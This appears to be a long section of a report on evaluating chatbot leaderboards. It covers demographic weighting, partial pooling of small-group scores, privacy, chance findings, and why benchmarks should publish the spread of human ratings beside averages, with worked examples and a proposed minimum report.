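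Census weighting corrects the overall score for this imbalance by weighting each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the votes. Suppose 58% of a site's votes come from people under 35, 34% from people aged 35 to 54, and 8% from people aged 55 and over. Model A wins 60% of the youngest group's votes against model B, 50% of the middle group's, and 40% of the oldest group's. Its raw win rate is 55%. If each group makes up a third of the population, its weighted win rate is 50%, so the two models tie.

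Weighting reduces precision because a few votes represent many people. In this example, each vote from the oldest group counts about four times as much as before, and 10,000 votes give only about the precision of 5,200 votes from a sample that matched the population. If the few older voters happen to be unusual, weighting also magnifies their quirks. Census weights can't correct for differences the census doesn't record. People over 55 who do paid online studies are probably more at ease with computers than others their age, so HUMAINE may underestimate the effect of age.

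Weighting corrects for groups that are underrepresented in the data, but it doesn't give a small group more influence than its share of the population. If 5% of the population wants something different, that group has 5% of the weight in a perfectly weighted score. The overall score can still hide the group's preferences completely, so the group needs a separate score.

HUMAINE makes scores for small groups more reliable by partial pooling, which draws each group's result towards the overall mean. The pull is strong when the group has few votes and weak when it has many. In its simplest form,

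pooled estimate = w × group's win rate + (1 − w) × overall win rate

w = τ² / (τ² + 0.25/n)

where n is the number of votes from the group and τ is how widely groups' true win rates usually spread around the overall one. Suppose τ is 5 points, a model wins 50% of all votes, and it wins 60% of the votes from one group.

| Votes from the group | Weight on the group's own votes | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
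| 5 | 5% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 384 | 79% | 57.9% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 59.5% |

With five votes, 60% means three votes to two, which is too little evidence to report as a difference, and pooling prevents it from being reported as one. HUMAINE's full statistical model also estimates from the data how much preferences vary by age, ethnicity and politics, and it combines evidence from all the pairs in which a language model appears.

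Pooling can hide real differences between groups. If 60% of a small group prefers the model, the pooled estimate will stay near 50% until many of its members have voted. A reader may then conclude that the group agrees with everyone else, when the analyst has too little data to tell. Publishing the number of votes and the raw win rate beside the pooled estimate avoids this misunderstanding.

### What leaderboards publish by group

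Scale AI's site, SEAL Showdown, goes further than most in separating scores by user group. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, announced separate rankings by country, education, age and language. The voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for data work, and Scale checks their details. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they aren't paid to vote but get free access to leading models.

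These voters aren't a cross-section of the public. Scale AI reports that their median age is 31 and that 89% have at least a college degree. People with a high school education or less make up 5.1%, about the same share as the 5% group in the calculation above. The published ranking method adjusts for style and loading time but doesn't weight votes to match census demographics.

Gu reported that ChatGPT ranked first in Europe and tied with Claude for first on the other continents, with Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. Gemini's ties may be due to small samples, since those two continents have the fewest users. Showdown ranks one model below another only if their margins of error don't overlap, and smaller groups have wider margins.

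In the published figures, GPT-5 Chat led the best Gemini model by 53 points at launch, and their margins of error on the sides facing each other were 7 and 8 points. For a continent with a share s of the votes, the margins are about 1/√s times as wide. If each continent's share of votes matches its share of users, Africa, with 8.6% of users, has margins 3.4 times as wide, and the two models' margins just overlap there. They overlap easily in Oceania, which has 2.1% of users, but not on any other continent. Under this assumption, Gemini would have joined the tie in Africa and Oceania, and nowhere else, even if every continent had exactly the same preferences.

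Gemini also tied for first among users over 50. A small sample is less likely to explain this tie, because by the same calculation the group would have to cast less than about 9% of the votes. Users aged 55 and over made up 7.4%, and those aged 45 to 54 another 12.4%, so the over-50s probably cast more than that. HUMAINE found the same trend with different voters, which makes the result more believable.

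In January 2026, Showdown added rankings by profession. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, found that software engineers rated four Claude 4.5 models higher on coding tasks than other users did. They also tested whether profession helps predict votes in general. The test statistic was 393, or 305 after they controlled for prompt topic, whereas it would average 209 if profession made no difference.

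That is well beyond chance if the votes are independent, but the effect is small. If the test used all of the roughly 108,000 comparisons described, these figures correspond to a typical change of only 1.5 to 2 percentage points in a model's chance of winning. Profession may matter much more for particular models and tasks, as the result for engineers suggests.

Arena's changelog for late April to October 2026 lists new models, new methods and leaderboards for new kinds of task, including an index of how reliably AI agents behave. It lists no scores by user group, though Arena can rank models on prompts in a single language.

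Fixed benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and Arena-Hard-Auto divide their scores by subject. They couldn't easily report scores by rater group, because few of their labels or verdicts come from people. General advice on benchmark design hasn't included reporting by group either. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. The 14 on design include reporting a human performance level and describing the intended users, but none covers scores by user group. Most of the 24 benchmarks they assessed didn't even report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and group scores are almost impossible to interpret without that information.

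### Privacy

Reporting scores by group requires personal information that many sites don't collect. LMArena tells visitors that the conversations and votes it shares are anonymous and never linked to them. Showdown's rankings by profession rely on job titles from users' résumés, which most people wouldn't share to compare two chatbots.

The risk of identifying someone is greatest when a site publishes individual prompts with the writer's background attached. A question about a rare illness from a Black supporter of Reform UK could identify the writer. HUMAINE has only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

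A site can avoid most of this risk by publishing group totals and keeping individual records private. It can let people decline any demographic question, as Ali and colleagues did. It can also withhold results for groups below a minimum size, although this hides the smallest minorities again. A separate study of paid volunteers is often better, because a few thousand people who agree to share their background can supply group scores without the site questioning millions of visitors.

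### Differences within groups

Members of a group often disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and found values from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer model A, guessing a person's choice from their age will be right 55% of the time. The score for "older users" will then misrepresent the 45% of them who don't prefer model A, for the same reason that an overall score misrepresents a minority.

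This is a strong argument against choosing a person's chatbot by their age or ethnicity, but group scores can still be useful. A developer who finds that older people consistently prefer another model can read their conversations and look for the cause. It may be small print, unexplained jargon or poor answers about pensions, and fixing any of these would also help younger people with the same problem.

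Combining categories gives more detail but soon leaves too little data for each group. HUMAINE's formula treats being over 55 as having the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. Petrova and colleagues checked this kind of assumption by comparing how often each combination of groups chose a tie. Combined effects accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the categories.

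The higher figures may be mostly noise. The largest gap, 8.5 points, came from pairing politics with ethnicity in Britain, where some combinations had very few people. With 26 observations and a tie rate near 10%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 6 points. In the United States, where every combination had at least 170 observations, no gap exceeded 2 points. When the researchers combined age, ethnicity and politics, nearly half of the groups had fewer than 100 observations.

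### Chance findings and the choice of groups

Twenty-two strata and 28 models give 616 separate scores. If the groups did not differ at all and an analyst tested each score at the usual 5% level, about 31 would still look different by chance. A news story reporting that some group strongly dislikes a model could easily be based on one of these chance differences.

Ali and colleagues' regressions compare demographic groups with reference groups 70 times, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. A strict correction for 70 tests requires a p-value below about 0.0007, and three of the seven clearly meet it: men saw less stereotyping than women, Black participants found answers more sensitive than white participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 found them less helpful than the youngest group did. The differences between conservatives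 and liberals don't meet it, nor does the headline result that men find answers less toxic. The results that miss the threshold may well be real, but they need repeating with new participants.

Partial pooling reduces false alarms. Analysts can also name the groups they will test before they see the votes, and confirm any surprising result on votes they have set aside. This confirmation is especially valuable for reversals between language groups, which were based on a few dozen votes per pair.

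Researchers still have to choose which groups to compare. HUMAINE covers age, ethnicity and politics but not gender or education, so it couldn't have found the gender differences that Ali and colleagues report. Neither study has a category for people who use a screen reader, or for people who want religious advice. Even a familiar category can hide differences among the people in it. For example, "Asian" in HUMAINE's British sample includes people whose families come from very different countries.

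A company that picks the groups after seeing the results can choose the ones that make its model look good. A benchmark's operators can prevent this by publishing one fixed list of groups to use for every model, with reasons for each choice. They could start with groups for whom there is already some evidence of a difference, such as older people, and ask users which others to add. A group too small for a reliable score could stay on the list with its vote count and the words "not enough data", so that readers don't mistake a missing score for evidence that the group agrees with everyone else.

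## Reporting the spread of preferences with the average

Group scores can reveal a dissatisfied minority only if its members share something the curators asked about, such as age. A measure of spread shows how far users' ratings lie from the average without dividing users into groups.

Suppose people rate two models, Plain and Bold, from 0 to 10. Everyone gives Plain a 6. For Bold, 60% of people give a 9 and 40% give a 1.5, so it also averages 6 (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1.5). When the same people compare the models directly, Bold wins 60% of the votes. A leaderboard would show a tie if it used average ratings and a win for Bold if it used votes. Readers couldn't tell from either result that Bold serves 40% of people badly. Its win rate, for example, would still be 60% if those people had rated it 5.9.

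The spread of the ratings does show it. Their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 0 for Plain and 3.67 for Bold.

### Five measures of spread

A benchmark could publish any of these statistics beside the average:

- The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For Bold, this is √(0.6 × 3² + 0.4 × 4.5²), or 3.67.
- Entropy measures how evenly people divide among the possible answers. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people who chose each answer. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 for an even split between two answers.
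- The share of disputed items is the percentage of prompts on which raters split by more than a chosen amount.
- The score of the worst-served tenth is the average rating from the 10% of users who rate the model lowest.
- The share of users above an acceptable level is the percentage whose average rating reaches a chosen minimum.

The table adds another model, Patchy, which gets a 0 from 10% of people and a 6.67 from everyone else, so it also averages 6. Each person gives a model the same rating on every prompt. A prompt counts as disputed if at least a quarter of people rate the answer below 5 and at least a quarter rate it above 5.

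| Statistic | Plain | Bold | Patchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Disputed items | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Worst-served tenth | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Users at 5 or above | 100% | 60% | 90% |

Ranking models by how little their ratings vary would be a mistake. Patchy has a smaller standard deviation than Bold, although its unhappiest users get nothing of value. Ratings can also vary because some users are very happy. If 60% of people gave a model 6 and 40% gave it 10, its standard deviation would be 1.96, yet nobody would be worse off than with Plain.

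Entropy does not depend on how far apart the ratings are. A model that gets a 7 from 60% of people and a 4.5 from 40% has the same entropy as Bold, but a standard deviation of only 1.22. Entropy works better for votes such as "A", "B" or "tie", where there is no distance to measure.

The two statistics at the bottom of the table come closest to showing whether a model serves some people badly, but they also have problems. Which model looks better can depend on the minimum level counted as acceptable. With a minimum of 5, Plain satisfies 100% of people and Bold satisfies 60%. With a minimum of 7, Plain satisfies nobody and Bold still satisfies 60%.

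Chance alone can also make a tenth of people look badly served. Suppose everyone's true average rating of a model is 6, but single ratings vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If each person rates one answer, the lowest tenth of ratings will average about 2.5. With ten ratings per person, the lowest tenth of people will still average only 4.9. Curators need several ratings from each person, and some correction for chance, before they can call anyone badly served.

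### Opposing camps and ordinary scatter

Two sets of ratings can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different shapes. On a scale from 0 to 4, half of raters might choose 1 and half 3, or three quarters might choose 2, an eighth 0 and an eighth 4. Both sets have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but only the first divides all the raters into two camps.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "Opposition Index" to distinguish such cases:

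index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters at the low end, middle and high end of the scale. If 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, the index is 1 for the two camps and 0.06 for the pattern with most people in the middle.

One of their examples is a comment that criticised men for insulting their girlfriends and repeated the insults. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. The raters may have disagreed over whether quoting an insult is offensive.

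The index is easy to calculate but crude. It gives the maximum score to a split between 1 and 3 and to a split between 0 and 4, although people disagree much more in the second. With five raters, one careless click at the far end of the scale raises the index from 0 to 0.4.

Curators have to collect ratings to learn how much people disagree, because models don't predict it reliably. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict how much ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic text would vary. The correlations between predicted and actual variance were only 0.29 to 0.45, and the models often underestimated opposition on the most divisive texts.

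### Why a confidence interval doesn't measure spread

Many leaderboards show a margin of error beside each score, which readers can mistake for a measure of how much people differ. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the standard deviation with the standard error among the most common data entry errors in such reviews.

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent ratings. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. If 100 people rate Bold once each, this margin is 0.72 points. With 10,000 people, it shrinks to 0.07 points and the interval runs from 5.93 to 6.07, although nobody gave Bold a rating near 6.

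The interval shows how precisely the benchmark has measured the average. It shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the standard deviation stays at 3.67 because more ratings don't reduce the disagreement between people.

### People, prompts and noise

Ratings vary because people differ, because a model does better on some prompts than on others, and because the same person can rate inconsistently. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate these sources of variation and add a fourth, the fit between a particular person and item.

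In this invented example, Ana and Ben each rate a model's answers to two prompts, then rate the same answers again a month later.

| Prompt | Ana's ratings | Ben's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fix some code | 10, 8 | 4, 2 |
| Write a letter | 4, 2 | 6, 4 |

The average is 5 and the total variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 7. It divides up as follows:

1. Ana's ratings average 6 and Ben's average 4. Each is 1 point from the overall average, so differences between people contribute 1² = 1.
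2. The code prompt averages 6 and the letter averages 4, so differences between prompts also contribute 1.
3. From these averages alone, one would expect Ana to rate the code answer 7 (5 + 1 + 1). Her two ratings average 9. All four combinations of person and prompt are 2 points from the expected value, so fit contributes 2² = 4.
4. Each rating is 1 point from that person's own average for that answer, so noise contributes 1.

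General differences between people and the fit between person and prompt together account for 5 of the 7 points. Ana likes the model's code and Ben prefers its letters, so a developer could raise both their ratings by adapting the answers. Separating fit from noise required the second round of ratings.

Chew and colleagues found all four sources in a dataset where people judged how two sentences relate logically. Their method also helps a curator judge whether a task has one shared answer or answers that differ between people, and so decide whether to combine the labels or keep the whole range.

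The share of variance that comes from differences between prompts varies by dataset. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates that it was 26% for human ratings on HelpSteer and about 0% on the HelpSteer2 validation set. For reward models scoring the same datasets, it was 34% to 65%. The spread of a reward model's scores is therefore a poor substitute for the spread of people's ratings.

Unevenness between prompts can affect users more than the average suggests. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing spend 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that weights every topic equally will understate how often users meet topics the model handles poorly if those topics are popular.

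Noise can be a large part of the total spread. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten people repeated 75 of these choices three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight.

If every vote has the same chance of being a slip, the earlier calculation for repeated votes gives a slip rate of 20%, and noise would account for at least 64% of the spread. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and a change from a preference to "about the same" appears to have counted as inconsistent. Even so, curators shouldn't assume that all of the spread in their ratings reflects taste.

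### Raters per item

Small panels miss a lot of disagreement. When people split 70/30 on an item, three randomly chosen raters all agree 37% of the time. The table shows how this rate changes with more raters, and how far a panel's split typically is from the true one.

| Raters | Chance that all agree | Typical error in the measured split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 26 points |
| 5 | 17% | 20 points |
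| 10 | 3% | 14 points |
| 25 | 0.01% | 9 points |
| 100 | Almost none | 5 points |

Small panels also make some statistics too low on average. The entropy of a 70/30 split is 0.88, but panels of three give an average of 0.58 and panels of five give 0.71. A benchmark with five raters per item would appear to show more disagreement than one with three, even if both drew raters from the same group of people. For the standard deviation, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of raters minus one before taking the square root removes most of this error.

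An early study with large panels found disagreement that smaller panels could easily have missed. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 96 raters in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. Each conversation had 40 raters, when three to five were common. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split with 15 to 25 people on each side. Three raters picked at random would all have agreed on 25% to 30% of these conversations.

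Aroyo and colleagues repeated the study four months later with 19 of the same raters. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Raters averaged about 10,000 questions per round, so ten contradictions are few, but 3,199 is about a third of that average.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how many raters a test needs. They simulated two models that rate text for safety or toxicity. One model's ratings came from the same pool as the human ratings, while the other's were the same except for random changes to 30%. They looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to reliably identify the better model.

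Two of the eight performance measures were accuracy and mean absolute error. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model matches the most common human label. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's ratings and people's, so it also reflects how people split. DICES is a set of 350 conversations that the same 123 people all rated, and Toxicity is a set of social media comments.

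| Dataset and measure | Total ratings | Best number per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |

These figures account for the fact that the same people rate many items. When the simulation ignored this, the best numbers for mean absolute error were 40 on DICES and 9 on Toxicity. A strict rater gives lower ratings to every item they see, so canceling out the strictness takes more people rather than more items.

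The results are good evidence that three to five raters are often too few, but the exact numbers are less reliable. The largest panel tested had 100 raters, so the best number of raters for DICES may be higher. Most Toxicity comments had only five real ratings, so a simulated panel of 20 reused the same five ratings. A benchmark of ten conversations would cover hardly any of what people ask about, however many people rated them.

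### More raters or more prompts

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of translation systems, makes nearly the opposite recommendation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators checking each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often one study's significant differences between systems reappeared in the same direction in another.

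For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Rankings were also much more stable when one person rated every system's translation of a document, because a strict rater then lowered all the systems' scores. Riley and colleagues caution that they studied only rankings by trained experts, with at most three ratings per item.

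The variance split explains most of the conflict. If the same K people rate all N prompts, the squared typical error of a model's average score is

people / K + prompts / N + (fit + noise) / (N × K)

where each word stands for the variance from that source. If a new person gives each rating, the "people" term is divided by N × K instead. The table applies this to 1,000 ratings with the variances from Ana and Ben's example.

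| Design | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, a new person for each | 0.08 |
| 200 prompts, the same 5 people | 0.46 |
| 10 prompts, the same 100 people | 0.34 |

Collecting one rating per prompt from many different people gives by far the best estimate of the average, but it can't show which prompts people disagree on. To find those, curators need many ratings of the same prompt. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also notes that the best way to allocate ratings depends on the purpose.

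The number of raters needed per item also depends on the measure. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), extra raters helped more than extra items when the measure was mean absolute error, which needed at least 25 raters per item on a test of 1,000 items. Extra items helped more when the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer to people's ratings, since a small change in a rating rarely changes which model is closer. But Pandita and colleagues later found that this count worked best with 100 ratings per item on two of their three datasets, so extra items aren't always the better choice for it.

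### Whether to require it

Benchmark operators, conferences and journals could require a measure of spread with every average. Companies are unlikely to report one voluntarily, because the maker of a model like Bold has no reason to publish a large standard deviation if competitors can keep theirs private.

Readers also seem to misjudge results when the spread is left out. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. People who saw only how precisely an average had been estimated often overestimated the effect of a treatment, while those who also saw the spread of individual outcomes judged it more accurately. The experiments didn't involve AI benchmarks, but a leaderboard that shows only averages and margins of error gives readers much the same information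 as the first group had.

Cost is a serious objection. Suppose 25 people rate a model's answer to each of 100 prompts, spending three minutes on each answer. At $14 an hour, the rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid, the ratings would cost $1,750 per model before fees, or $35,000 for twenty models. A large company can afford that, but a university group building a benchmark for a small language might not be able to.

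Extra ratings of the same prompts also use money that could have made the ranking more precise. Lee (2026) estimates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a study needs about 731 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference when one model wins 56% of the time. Of the Arena pairs with at least 200 votes for a winner, 17.6% had a split of 60/40 or closer.

Using the full range of ratings can save money. In Pandita and colleagues' simulations, evaluating with mean absolute error took a fifth as many ratings as evaluating with accuracy on DICES, and two fifths as many on Toxicity. Cost is a good reason not to require 25 raters for every benchmark, but it doesn't justify withholding ratings that the curators already have.

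Another objection is that a standard deviation partly measures raters' carelessness. A high repeat rate would answer this objection, but if the rate is low, readers can't safely interpret the spread as differences in taste. Comparisons between models are still useful if the same people rated them all, because their carelessness affects every model's ratings, though probably not equally.

Curators can also reduce the spread without changing anyone's preferences, most obviously by removing divisive prompts. Lee found that MT-Bench, which has a small set of chosen questions, had 1.5 times less variance between prompts than Arena. A low spread is therefore hard to interpret unless the curators also publish the spread measured before they removed any prompts.

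Companies could misuse the figures in marketing. If everyone rates a model 5, its ratings have no spread, and its maker could advertise it as "equally good for everyone". If 90% of people give another model an 8 and 10% give it a 6, the standard deviation is 0.6, yet every user is better off with that model. Companies could also choose whichever acceptable level suits them. Benchmark operators can make this harder by fixing the level in advance and always printing the spread next to the average, but they can't control what companies leave out of their advertisements.

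*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, errors or unclear guidelines, and signal if people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. A test that a program can mark, such as whether 17 × 23 is 391, needs no measure of human spread. But many tasks involve both correctness and preference. People may agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether its explanation is too long. A requirement to report spread could therefore exempt scores for correctness and apply to any score based on which answer people prefer.

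The case for requiring curators to publish the spread is strong where they already have several ratings per item, because doing so takes almost no extra work. It is weaker for live sites such as Arena, where only one person votes on each text comparison. These sites would need a separate panel study, which could cover a sample of prompts once or twice a year.

### A minimum report

Benchmark designers could collect ratings in two parts. To rank the models, they would use 500 prompts and have one person rate every model's answers to each prompt, with different people for different prompts. To measure the spread of preferences, they would pick 100 of those prompts at random and have a panel of 250 people each rate the answers to ten of them, so that every answer gets 25 ratings.

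For each model, the curators would publish at least:

- the average rating or win rate with its confidence interval, and the number of prompts, people and ratings behind it
- the standard deviation, with the shares that come from people, prompts and noise
- the score of the worst-served tenth, corrected for chance, and the share of people above a level that the curators fixed in advance
- the share of disputed prompts, with the panel size and the definition of "disputed"
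- how often people repeated their own ratings, based on at least 150 ratings given twice
- the number of prompts and ratings that the curators removed, with the spread before and after
- the individual ratings, with a random ID for each rater.

The main figures would fit on one line of a leaderboard. Bold's line would read "average 6.0 ± 0.3, standard deviation 3.7, worst-served tenth 1.5, 60% of people at 5 or above". Plain's would read "average 6.0 ± 0.0, standard deviation 0, worst-served tenth 6.0, 100% of people at 5 or above".

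Releasing rater IDs would let other researchers tell whether a low score reflects a strict rater or an unpopular answer. Pandita and colleagues point out that public benchmarks often omit these IDs. To protect privacy, the panel would include only volunteers who had agreed to the release.

Curators who can report only one item on the list should report the individual ratings, including those they removed. Other researchers can calculate most of the remaining figures from these ratings, which they couldn't recover from an average.
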